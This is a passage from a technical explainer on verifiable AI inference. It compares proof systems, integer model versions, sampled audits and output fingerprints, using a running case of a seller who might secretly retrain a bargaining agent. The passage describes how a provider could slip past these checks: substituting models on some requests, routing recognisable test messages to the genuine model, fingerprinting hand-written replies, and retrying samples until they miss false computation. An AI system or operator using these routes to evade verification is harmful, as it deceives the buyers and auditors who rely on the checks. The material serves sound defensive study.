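8. The scores are products of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. One sumcheck reduces them to claims about each set, and another leads back through the weight matrix that produced both sets and the numbers being averaged.
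9. A final normalisation step leads to the layer's input.

The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the proof repeats these steps until it reaches the first layer. There it checks the rows against a committed table that lists the starting row for each token in the vocabulary.

Each layer leaves claims about five weight matrices, so 64 layers leave at least 320 claims. The proof combines these claims in random proportions and opens the commitment once for all of them. If the seller has retrained the agent to accept 50, at least one matrix has changed, and its value at the random point will almost certainly differ from that of the committed matrix. An adapter also fails, because F has no step that adds the adapter's numbers to the product.

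### Pairings, curves and hashes

The questions and the commitment are largely separate parts of a proof system, so a designer can combine sumcheck with any of several kinds of commitment. The choice of commitment determines what the buyer has to assume.

| Commitment | Setup | Main assumptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Secret that everyone must destroy | Nobody kept the secret; certain elliptic-curve problems are hard | PLONK with KZG commitments |
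| Elliptic curves without pairings | Public | Discrete logarithms on the curve are hard to compute | NanoZK |
| Hash-based | Public | The hash function is secure | Sable, FlashProve |

Pairing-based commitments use an operation on elliptic curves called a pairing and can give very short proofs. In the common KZG scheme, someone generates a secret number τ, publishes values derived from it and then destroys τ. To open a polynomial f at a point z, the prover proves that f(z) = v by showing that f(X) − v is divisible by X − z. The verifier tests this only at τ, so anyone who knows τ can forge an opening for any v by dividing f(τ) − v by τ − z.

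In the running case, the buyer therefore cannot accept a setup that the seller ran alone. Groth16, an older pairing-based system, needs a new setup for every program, while PLONK needs only one. Any number of programs can share that setup, and further participants can update it. If at least one participant destroys their share of the secret, nobody can forge a proof.

Elliptic-curve commitments without pairings, such as NanoZK's, avoid the secret used in a trusted setup. Wang says that ZK-DeepSeek needs no trusted setup, but also that it uses an updatable reference string like PLONK's. Both statements can be true only if the string was generated publicly, without a secret, so a buyer should ask how it was made.

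A large quantum computer could break both kinds of elliptic-curve commitment, but probably not hash-based ones. This matters little for a proof used in a negotiation that ends the same day, but more for one kept for years as evidence, because someone might eventually be able to forge one like it. Hash-based proofs are typically much larger, megabytes rather than kilobytes.

### Separate layers or one proof for the whole model

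NanoZK produces a separate proof for each layer of the model. Each proof refers to commitments to the layer's input and output, and one layer's output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment. Otherwise, the seller could prove each layer correctly on values that the previous layer never produced. Separate proofs need less memory and can be generated in parallel, but the buyer has to check all of them. The chances of error also add up across layers, although Wang calculates a total of only about 3 × 10^−37 for 32 layers.

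Solberg instead carries claims backwards through the whole model in a single proof. To save memory, the prover keeps only the values passed between layers and recalculates each layer's other values when it needs them.

ZK-DeepSeek combines the two approaches through recursion, in which a new proof shows that earlier proofs are valid. The prover splits each matrix into small pieces, proves each piece separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. The final proof is the same size however large the model is, but the prover must do extra work to prove that the earlier proofs are valid.

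### What the buyer trusts instead of a chip

With hash-based commitments, the main cryptographic assumption is that the hash function has no exploitable weakness. The security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the function's outputs as truly random, an idealisation that is common in cryptography though no real function satisfies it. Unlike the secrecy of a chip's key, the hash function's security does not depend on whether the seller has physical access to the machine.

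The buyer also relies on the proof system's equations being right. If the equations for one rounding step permit two answers, a proof of the wrong one will still pass. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for its protocol. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The project includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof.

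The seller's proving program has not been formally verified, but this is less of a risk for the buyer, because a correct verifier rejects any bad proof that a bug produces. The risk is greater for the seller, since a program that generates its random masks badly could produce valid proofs that leak the weights.

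## How large a model can be proved, and is it the model that is served?

Proof systems can now handle a model with about 400 billion weights if it uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. For models that use every weight for every token, Sable can handle up to about 32 billion weights. In both cases the proof covers an integer version of the model, which often picks a different next token from the floating-point model that a company would normally serve.

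In 2024 the limit was much lower. zkLLM, by Sun, Li and Zhang, proved a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model reading 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU, after a one-off 986 seconds to commit to the weights. A year later zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, proved GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. Qu and colleagues do not state how many tokens this covered, but they report 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Both systems hide the weights. Comparing them with Sable, Solberg points out that both approximate the model's non-linear functions and do not specify the exact integer arithmetic that the provider must use when serving the model.

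### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. They tested it on a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so a token uses 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion weights.

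The commitment covers all the weights, but the prover only has to prove the arithmetic that took place. It also moves the weights through the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. According to Help Net Security, it therefore needs only one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

On one H100 with 24 CPU cores, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second by working on 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at once. Solberg reports that this batch takes 223 seconds. Each request uses about 9.3 seconds of GPU time, but the customer waits almost four minutes for the proof. The proof is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but this adds almost no time per request because so many requests share the commitment.

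Infobae cites Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve proves tokens more than 5,000 times faster, although the two tests may have used different hardware.

Proving is still far slower than running the model. Per GPU, it took about 72 times as long as processing the same text with vLLM, which ran an 8-bit copy of Maverick on eight H100s, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Both figures compare proving with processing a prompt, where a GPU handles many tokens in parallel. Generating a reply takes longer per token because the model needs each token before it can compute the next, so the ratio for a long reply would be lower.

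The main benchmark checked only one token per request. When a model reads 1,024 tokens, it predicts the next token at every position. By default, FlashProve compares only the last of these predictions with the text, so the proof shows only that one token is the model's top choice given the text before it. If the seller's agent replies "No, I cannot go below 80" and the proof checks only "80", the earlier words count as input, and the seller could have written them instead of the model.

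Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible because most of the work is proving the computation behind the predictions, which is the same either way. A buyer therefore has good reason to insist that the proof cover the whole reply. But Solberg notes that FlashProve's option for checking every token of a stored reply uses a looser test than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling or where the reply ends, so a reply that the seller has cut short still passes.

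The 17-second figure is for the fast C++ verifier, which lacks the formal guarantee of the slow Lean verifier, so a buyer could run both on an important proof.

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. A system prompt with detailed bargaining instructions could take up much of that limit before the buyer makes an offer. Ticong adds that the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact and that Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its Claude services.

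### Sable

Sable, also from November 2026, handles longer conversations and proves more about each reply. One proof covers every generated token, the random choices derived from the buyer's nonce, and the rule for where the reply ends. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Random sampling added no measurable time.

Four such sequences in a single proof took 253 seconds, less than three times as long as one, because they share the work on the weights. One sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total length as the four, took 398 seconds. It took longer because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in its sequence, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence's length. When Solberg tried a sequence of about 32,000 tokens, the GPU ran out of memory.

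These proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version on the same text with Solberg's own software. The 4,096-token proof takes about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point copy in SGLang, close to FlashProve's ratio. Both of Solberg's comparisons use long prompts followed by only 16 generated tokens.

The proofs are large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens and 346 MiB for 16,384. Solberg plans to use recursion to shrink them and to stop them from leaking the weights, but has so far built only the component that proves the verifier's hash calculations. That component would add an estimated 5.5 seconds to a 4,096-token proof.

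Sable gains less than FlashProve from mixtures of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but its 4,096-token proof took 84.7 seconds. The work of proving attention and committing to all 30.5 billion weights does not shrink when each token uses fewer experts.

### DeepProve and Attestable

DeepProve, a system from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, handles smaller models but verifies proofs faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. A distributed version of the prover reaches 1,855 tokens per minute.

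Attestable, another company, claims speeds similar to Sable's but has published much less. It reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, while Sable's figures for Qwen2.5-32B work out at 41 to 65. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says that Attestable's claims concern Gemma 4 31B with up to 16,000 tokens, and that the company has neither named its proof system nor published a soundness analysis. Infobae reports that Attestable's code is not public either. The claimed speed is believable because Sable comes close to it on a model of similar size. But without a soundness analysis, a buyer cannot judge how hard it would be to make a false proof pass.

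### Comparing the systems

The table brings these figures together. A dash means that the sources above do not give the figure.

| System and model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time or speed | Proof size | Verification | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 1 A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | Not stated | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1 H100, 24 CPU cores | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads | Yes |
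| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s on one core | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s on one core | No |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | – | – | 174 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | – | – | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 s | – |
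| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | – | Up to 16,000 | 53–77 tokens per second (company's claim) | – | – | Claimed |

The rows differ in what was proved as well as in speed. FlashProve's 223 seconds cover 24 short requests with one checked token each, while Sable's 92.5 seconds cover one longer request and all the tokens of its reply. Short requests also avoid most of the computation that attention requires. But FlashProve hides the weights, which takes extra work that Sable's prover does not do.

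Solberg removes some of these differences by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. For zkLLM this gives

803 s / (13 billion × 2,048) ≈ 30 trillionths of a second

FlashProve needs 0.56 trillionths, and Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.4 to 6.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. By this measure, the best systems of 2026 are about 40 to 60 times faster than zkLLM. Some of the improvement comes from the hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed.

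### The cost of proving a reply

Solberg uses a public price of $2.50 per hour for the RTX PRO 6000. At that price, a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs

92.5 / 3,600 × $2.50 ≈ $0.064

or 6.4 cents, and one covering 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Proving four sequences together lowers the price to 4.4 cents each, but whoever checks a combined Sable proof has to see all four conversations, so the seller cannot combine those of different buyers. If an H100 with its CPU cores also cost $2.50 per hour, which is only an assumption, FlashProve's 9.3 seconds would come to about 0.65 cents for 1,024 tokens.

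If the prices in the running case are in dollars, these amounts hardly matter, because the sale creates a gain of $80 for the two sides to divide. Each of the agent's replies needs its own proof, since earlier replies enter later proofs only as input, but proving ten replies in conversations of up to 4,096 tokens would cost at most 64 cents.

The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. With Sable, the buyer would wait a minute and a half for the proof, download 135 MiB and spend another 19 seconds checking it. The seller can send the reply immediately and the proof later, but a buyer who has just received a refusal should wait for the proof before raising the offer.

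The cost matters much more for a busy service. Proving a million replies of this length would cost about $64,000, while proving one in a hundred of them would cost $640. If a proof takes k times as much computing as the reply and the provider proves a fraction q of replies, total computing is multiplied by 1 + qk. With k at 50, this factor is 51 if the provider proves every reply and 1.5 if it proves one in a hundred. A service that needs 1,000 GPU-hours for ordinary replies would need another 500 to prove one in a hundred, whereas confidential mode with well-adapted software adds about 31.

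The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. This is easy to arrange with an integer version of the model, because the calculation is deterministic. The provider can keep the text and the nonce, and produce a proof only if someone asks for it later.

Occasional proofs are useful to an auditor who watches a service over time. If the provider alters 300 replies and each has a 1% chance of selection, the auditor has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of selecting at least one. If a buyer receives one important refusal, the audit has only a 1% chance of covering it, so the buyer would do better to pay the 6.4 cents.

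### How far the integer version departs from the original

A proof about the integer version does not directly prove anything about the floating-point model it came from. Solberg measured the difference by giving both versions the same Wikipedia text and comparing their most likely next token at 296,815 positions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed at 86.3% of positions.

The table compares Solberg's integer versions with the original 16-bit models and with FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means lower quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

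| Model | Version | Agreement with original | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
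| | FP8 | 95.9% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

Many services already run an 8-bit copy, so the original is not always the right comparison. But the tokens from the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differ from the original's about three times as often as the FP8 copy's do. On the two tests, the integer versions lose between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points, far less than the differences in tokens might suggest, because many of the differing tokens still lead to the same final answer.

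Average scores can hide a change in behaviour. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, and the integer version began 527 that way. A bargaining agent could likewise keep its general ability while becoming more or less willing to concede. An audit of the floating-point agent therefore doesn't show how the integer version behaves, so the auditor has to test the version that the proof covers.

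FlashProve's integer version shows a similar gap. According to Solberg, its top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% on another. Solberg adds that the FlashProve team reports no results on task benchmarks.

The FlashProve team also compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer version's top choices. Ticong reports that none matched at every position. The team only scored these replies and did not generate full proofs for them.

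This result is less surprising given how small mismatch rates compound over a long reply. If each token independently had a 99% chance of matching, a 200-token reply would have only a 13% chance of matching completely. At 93% per token, the chance would be less than one in a million. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mismatches are not independent and a model usually predicts its own replies better than it predicts Wikipedia. Still, a provider that serves ordinary floating-point replies cannot expect to prove them afterwards with an exact test.

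### Closing the gap with more precise integers

Solberg made one step of the integer version more precise at a time to find the source of the errors. In Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for attention's queries and keys removed 37% of the excess perplexity. More precision in the softmax or the SiLU curve made almost no difference. The remaining 63% comes from steps that Solberg did not vary, most likely the 8-bit inputs to the matrix products.

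With the extra bits, the attention scores would no longer fit in the lookup table for exponentials, so the prover would have to round every score first. Solberg estimates that this would increase the proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

Solberg found a better way to divide the available precision between queries and keys in the Qwen3 models. Without changing the proof, this removed 23% of the excess perplexity for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The present gap is therefore partly due to calibration, and later integer versions may come closer to the originals.

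### Accepting a looser match

One way to deal with the gap is to keep serving the floating-point model and let the proof accept tokens that are not the integer version's top choice. FlashProve has an optional policy of this kind. Ticong warns that the meaning of a pass then depends on the chosen limits, and that a pass does not establish how the text was generated.

A limit on the number of mismatches would not protect the buyer well. Suppose the policy accepts a 40-token reply with up to four mismatches. The seller can change the agent's opening "Yes" to "No" and let the agent continue from there. The test checks each later token given the text before it, and a refusal is a natural continuation of "No", so the reply may contain only one mismatch and pass.

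A limit on how far each token may score below the top choice works better, but it has to be loose enough to accept honest replies. On MMLU questions, Solberg found that the integer versions shifted the gap in score between the two leading answers by 1.8 to 2.3 units. Each unit corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so a tolerance of 2 units would accept a token about seven times less likely than the top choice. If the agent gave "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" 12%, the seller could choose either. These measurements come from Sable, and a more accurate integer version would need less tolerance.

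A tolerance like this matters less when the agent strongly favours one choice. If training has made the announced agent almost certain to refuse 50, an acceptance will fall far below the limit and fail the check. A looser match can therefore expose a smaller model or a retrained agent that behaves very differently, but it still lets the seller determine close decisions, which may arise in bargaining when offers are near the floor.

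### Serving the integer version

The other way is to serve the integer version, which removes the gap between the reply and the proof. Solberg wrote software that does this and compared it with SGLang on the same GPU, using prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512. With one request at a time, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generated 27.5 tokens per second after the first token, compared with 25.3 for the FP8 copy. With 32 requests at a time, it generated 429 tokens per second, compared with 542.

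The integer version is slowest at reading prompts, where its exact attention calculation takes longer and the software processes only two requests at a time. When Solberg included this time, the service produced 213 tokens per second with 32 requests, about 42% less than FP8 (366) and slightly more than the original 16-bit model (196).

An input for which the integer version is undefined would also leave the seller without a proof. Solberg tested the three models on about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, and found no such case. Someone who knows the weights could still search for such an input, and a seller might use it as an excuse for a missing proof. If the model is open, the buyer can check this excuse by repeating the calculation.

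In the running case, serving the integer version is the better choice, because the seller has promised the buyer only an agent that refuses any price below 80, not a well-known model. The seller can announce the integer version as its agent from the start, publish a commitment to it and have an auditor test it. The original model then no longer matters to the buyer, and a small loss on general benchmarks matters little if the agent bargains as announced.

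A company that sells access to a well-known model has more to lose by switching to a new version. Its customers and evaluators already know the floating-point version, and it would have to replace its inference software and repeat its testing. Song argues that the commitment should instead cover the floating-point computation the company actually runs.

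## Can sampled checks or fingerprints replace a full proof?

A verifier who has the weights can re-run the model on the same input and often needs no proof. Without the weights, methods that need less computation than a full proof can show that a provider ran mostly the right computation, but they can miss a change to a single word. They may be enough for a customer who suspects the provider of serving a smaller model, but not for a buyer who has received one refusal and must decide whether to raise the offer.

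### Testing the replies

Anyone can send a service a few hundred messages and compare the replies with those of a reference copy of the advertised model. The provider doesn't have to cooperate, but it can escape detection by substituting another model on only some requests. Cai and colleagues examined a statistical test that counts how often two sets of replies have the same token in the same position. They mixed replies from 70-billion-weight Llama models with replies from 8-bit copies. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is also how often it flags an honest service by mistake.

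A provider can also recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. Standard benchmark questions are easy to spot, and so is a buyer who repeats an offer of 79 two hundred times. The seller could pass the test messages to the announced agent and use another agent for real negotiations.

Honest services differ from one another too, because providers choose their own sampling settings and default system prompts. A test that ignores this will accuse honest providers, while a test lenient enough to allow for it may catch nobody. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) handles the problem in three steps:

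1. The auditor runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how surprising the reply is, compared with what that model would typically write.
2. The auditor finds the one temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, at which the whole batch looks typical. This removes differences that affect every reply alike.
3. The auditor counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. An honest service may have up to 5 to 8 of these in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

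Mei and colleagues set these limits with replies they generated themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When they tried the method on 26 real services that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, an audit of 200 requests detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The requests for one audit cost less than $0.16.

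The method's audits flagged one very similar substitute, the previous release of the same model, at most 7% of the time when it ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long replies. An agent retrained only to accept a lower price might resemble the original just as closely. A passed audit also applies to the service as a whole, so it gives little evidence about any one reply. The method needs only text from the provider, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights to score that text.

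### Fingerprints of a reply

A verifier that has the weights can check a reply much faster than the provider generated it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Because of floating-point variation, the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to accept between its own computation and the provider's.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint along with the reply. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The fingerprint for a 200-token reply takes about 2 KB, including one more set of values for the prompt. The verifier runs the model over the same text and compares its values with the provider's.

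Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In 2,000 test queries, 99.5% of the exponents matched exactly among the top 128 values, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

The tolerance comes from measurements of honest runs. In 16-bit inference, a fingerprint fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or by a median of more than 8. Across different GPUs, the worst honest run had an average mantissa difference of 6.3 and a median of 4. With these limits, Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed substitutions among four models. The check also rejected every reply written under one of three altered system prompts, including one that told the model to praise tacos. It had much less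 margin when separating 8-bit from 16-bit inference.

A fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the reply. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can write the text with a cheap model, then run the advertised model over it to produce a genuine fingerprint. In the running example, the seller could type "No, not below 80" by hand and obtain a valid fingerprint from the announced agent, even if the agent would have accepted the offer.

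### Repeating the random choices

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, so an honest provider has almost no freedom in what it returns.

Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the agent gives "80" a score of 3.0 and "82" a score of 2.9, and the seed produces noise of 0.2 for "80" and 0.5 for "82". The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent should write "82". If the reply contains "80" instead, the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain, but a word whose total is −1 would leave a gap of 4.4, which is much harder to explain.

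More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. For the rest, the verifier averages the gaps over a batch of tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware. With 300-token batches, a random batch from a 4-bit copy of the model scored worse than a random honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. A second method compares compressed internal values and needs only 2 tokens for the same accuracy, but like TOPLOC it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

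Accepting more kinds of hardware makes small changes harder to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two GPU generations were large enough to hide a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Averaging can also hide a single altered word in a long reply, so a buyer should look at the largest gap as well as the average.

These methods can replace a full proof when the model is open and the seller reveals the complete input and the seed. If the seller also agrees to fixed hardware and software that always add numbers in the same order, the buyer can demand an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues note that customers can already spot-check open models without the provider's help, by requesting replies with no randomness and regenerating them on a trusted copy of the model.

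### Sensitivity to retraining

In the running case, the main worry is a slightly retrained agent. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured how much a little training changes a model's output scores. After one training step on one text, the scores for a three-token sequence had moved by a total of at least 471, while rounding differences between honest runs never exceeded 10.9. The tests used small models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, but they suggest that even brief retraining shifts the scores far more than rounding does.

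Pal and colleagues use this to reduce the verifier's work. The customer hides three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compares the returned scores with a list that a trusted party has prepared. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on nearly all of them. The customer doesn't need to run the model, but the method assumes that the weights are public. It also requires running the model on encrypted text, which is far slower than ordinary inference.

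### Why closed weights rule this out

The verifier needs the weights, the full input and the seed to repeat a calculation. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has all of these. The seller in the running case has good reason to withhold the weights, because a buyer who had them could search on their own computer for a message that makes the agent concede.

An auditor could hold the weights in confidence and regenerate selected replies on the buyer's behalf. The buyer would then have to trust the auditor and know that the auditor has the weights now in use.

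### Opening random parts of a trace

A verifier without the model's weights can check parts of a calculation if the provider commits to a trace of it before knowing which random entries the verifier will ask to see. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies the same rule to fingerprints by requiring the provider to commit to features of the model's internal state before the verifier's query arrives. The provider therefore cannot serve replies from another model and run the advertised one only to answer the query. This protocol added at most 2.1% overhead to inference with 32 requests at a time.

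Anchuri and colleagues check a random path through the network, from output to input. The verifier picks one output value and asks for the values that feed into it. It multiplies them by the committed weights, adds the results and checks the total against the output value. It then repeats the check on one of those inputs, and so on back to the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated values, but two models that give different answers often differ noticeably only in their late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass.

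For Llama-2-7B, the provider produces about 3.4 MB of evidence in milliseconds. Full proofs of models this size took minutes in 2024. The protocol is faster because the provider opens values it has already computed and performs no cryptography on the arithmetic.

The security argument is correspondingly narrower. It assumes trace separation, meaning that two models with substantially different outputs also have detectably different traces. From this, Anchuri and colleagues argue that a provider cannot pass off one model's trace as another's. They do not prove that nobody can construct a false trace to pass the check, but they tried several methods, including gradient descent, and all of them failed.

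An agent retrained to accept 50 may behave exactly like the original until someone makes a low offer, and trace separation provides little evidence about models this similar. The protocol also reveals the values and weights it opens, so a seller who wants to keep its agent secret could not use it without added masking.

CommitLLM, developed by LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, applies the same idea to open models in ordinary service. According to LambdaClass, the provider sends a short receipt with each reply and opens the trace only when a customer challenges it. The Center reports that recording the trace adds 12% to 14% overhead to serving. That is roughly four times the overhead of confidential mode with well-adapted software. Checking a reply from Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on a CPU, or about a quarter of a second for 200 tokens.

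### One false step among many

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. The prover divides an integer version of a model into chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. It then proves the first and last chunks, which connect the trace to the prompt and the answer, and a random selection of the rest. In the test on Llama-2-70B, which was divided into 163 chunks, the prover proved the first, the last and three others.

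If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, the test has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. An auditor who could examine the same fault repeatedly would need 37 audits for a 50% chance of finding it and 160 for a 95% chance, but the buyer has only one refusal to check and so gets only one audit.

A full proof also checks only random positions, but its error-correcting code makes even a single wrong number change many positions. A sampled trace has no such code, so a false chunk affects only itself. Lim and Yong note that proving each selected chunk more rigorously would not help, because the false chunk would usually not be selected.

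Sampling also cuts proving time by less than the share of chunks skipped. Proving 7 of the 47 chunks (15%) of a smaller model, TinyLlama, took 22% as long as proving all of them. For Llama-2-70B, proving the five chunks took 21 minutes on a large CPU server.

The provider must not be able to choose the sample. If the sample depends only on a hash of the provider's own commitment, the provider can retry in private, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, until the sample avoids the false chunks. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. With half the chunks false and three samples, about one attempt in eight succeeds, so a cheating provider would need about a tenth of a second. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the auditor accept one commitment per request and only then send a fresh random value.

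### How many samples are enough

If a share s of the computation is false, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − s, and k independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − s)^k

Suppose the buyer wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that every sample misses the false part of the computation. If half of the computation is false, 20 samples are enough, because 0.5^20 is just under one in a million. If a tenth is false, the buyer needs 132 samples, and if 1% is false, 1,375. The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share that is false.

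Song's FlashProve-Next uses more samples because its default mode has no live verifier to prevent such retries.

| False share to detect | Samples for a one-in-a-million miss, with a live verifier | Samples in FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 315 |
| 30% | 39 | 615 |
| 20% | 62 | 981 |
| 10% | 132 | 2,073 |

Song divides the samples equally among three pools, so the first row has 105 in each. If half of a pool is false, the probability that all 105 samples miss the false half is 2^−105. A provider that made 2^64 attempts would have about a 2^−41 chance of escaping detection, or one in two trillion. Catching a pool that is 10% false instead of 50% takes 6.6 times as many samples, and roughly 6.6 times the proving time.

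### What FlashProve-Next tolerates

FlashProve-Next checks the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. An added component records intermediate values while the inference program runs as usual, and the proof is produced later. For each sampled block of computation, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within a margin for rounding. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, rounding errors from earlier steps do not accumulate and the margin can stay small. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest results fell outside its margin.

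The prototype is still far from a commercial service. Its main result is a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The proof used 153 samples and a random seed from outside, and took 450 seconds on a GPU. Sable needed about a fifth of that time for a model about 50 times as large, though it proves an integer version of the model and does not hide the weights. Song has not yet completed the argument that the newest version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

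The default thresholds are also generous. Song states that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and stay within the rules. By the formula above, 105 samples would almost certainly catch a false share of 49%, so the threshold is best understood as the limit of what Song guarantees. Smaller false shares are a greater danger. If 10% of one pool is false, a single attempt escapes detection about once in 64,000 times, so at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt a provider could find a sample that misses the false part in about 13 minutes.

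Song chose the defaults to catch providers who want to save money. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, nearly all of the computation is false. The same is true if it stores all the weights less precisely, because Song also counts the steps that depend on those weights. A provider that cheated on less than half of the computation would have to keep both models running and would save less than half the cost.

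The seller in the running case wants to change an answer, which may require only one false token. In a 400-token reply, 105 random samples would miss that token about three times in four. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the reply by a provider that has done all the computation. It also excludes a provider that redraws its own share of the randomness until it likes the result. Lower thresholds would not solve this, because reliably detecting one false token in 400 would require checking nearly all of them.

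Checks on individual steps can also miss a false calculation that is internally consistent. In Song's example, a provider replaces the model's internal record of the prompt with zeros after an early layer, and the later layers calculate correctly from those zeros. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as false. Nobody has measured how this would affect the replies.

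### Anthropic's internal check

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its production service come from a specific set of model weights, according to a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. While building it, the company began signing all token traffic inside its systems, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference". It says the aim is high assurance that nothing has altered the stream of tokens, and that a formal proof is only one way to get it.

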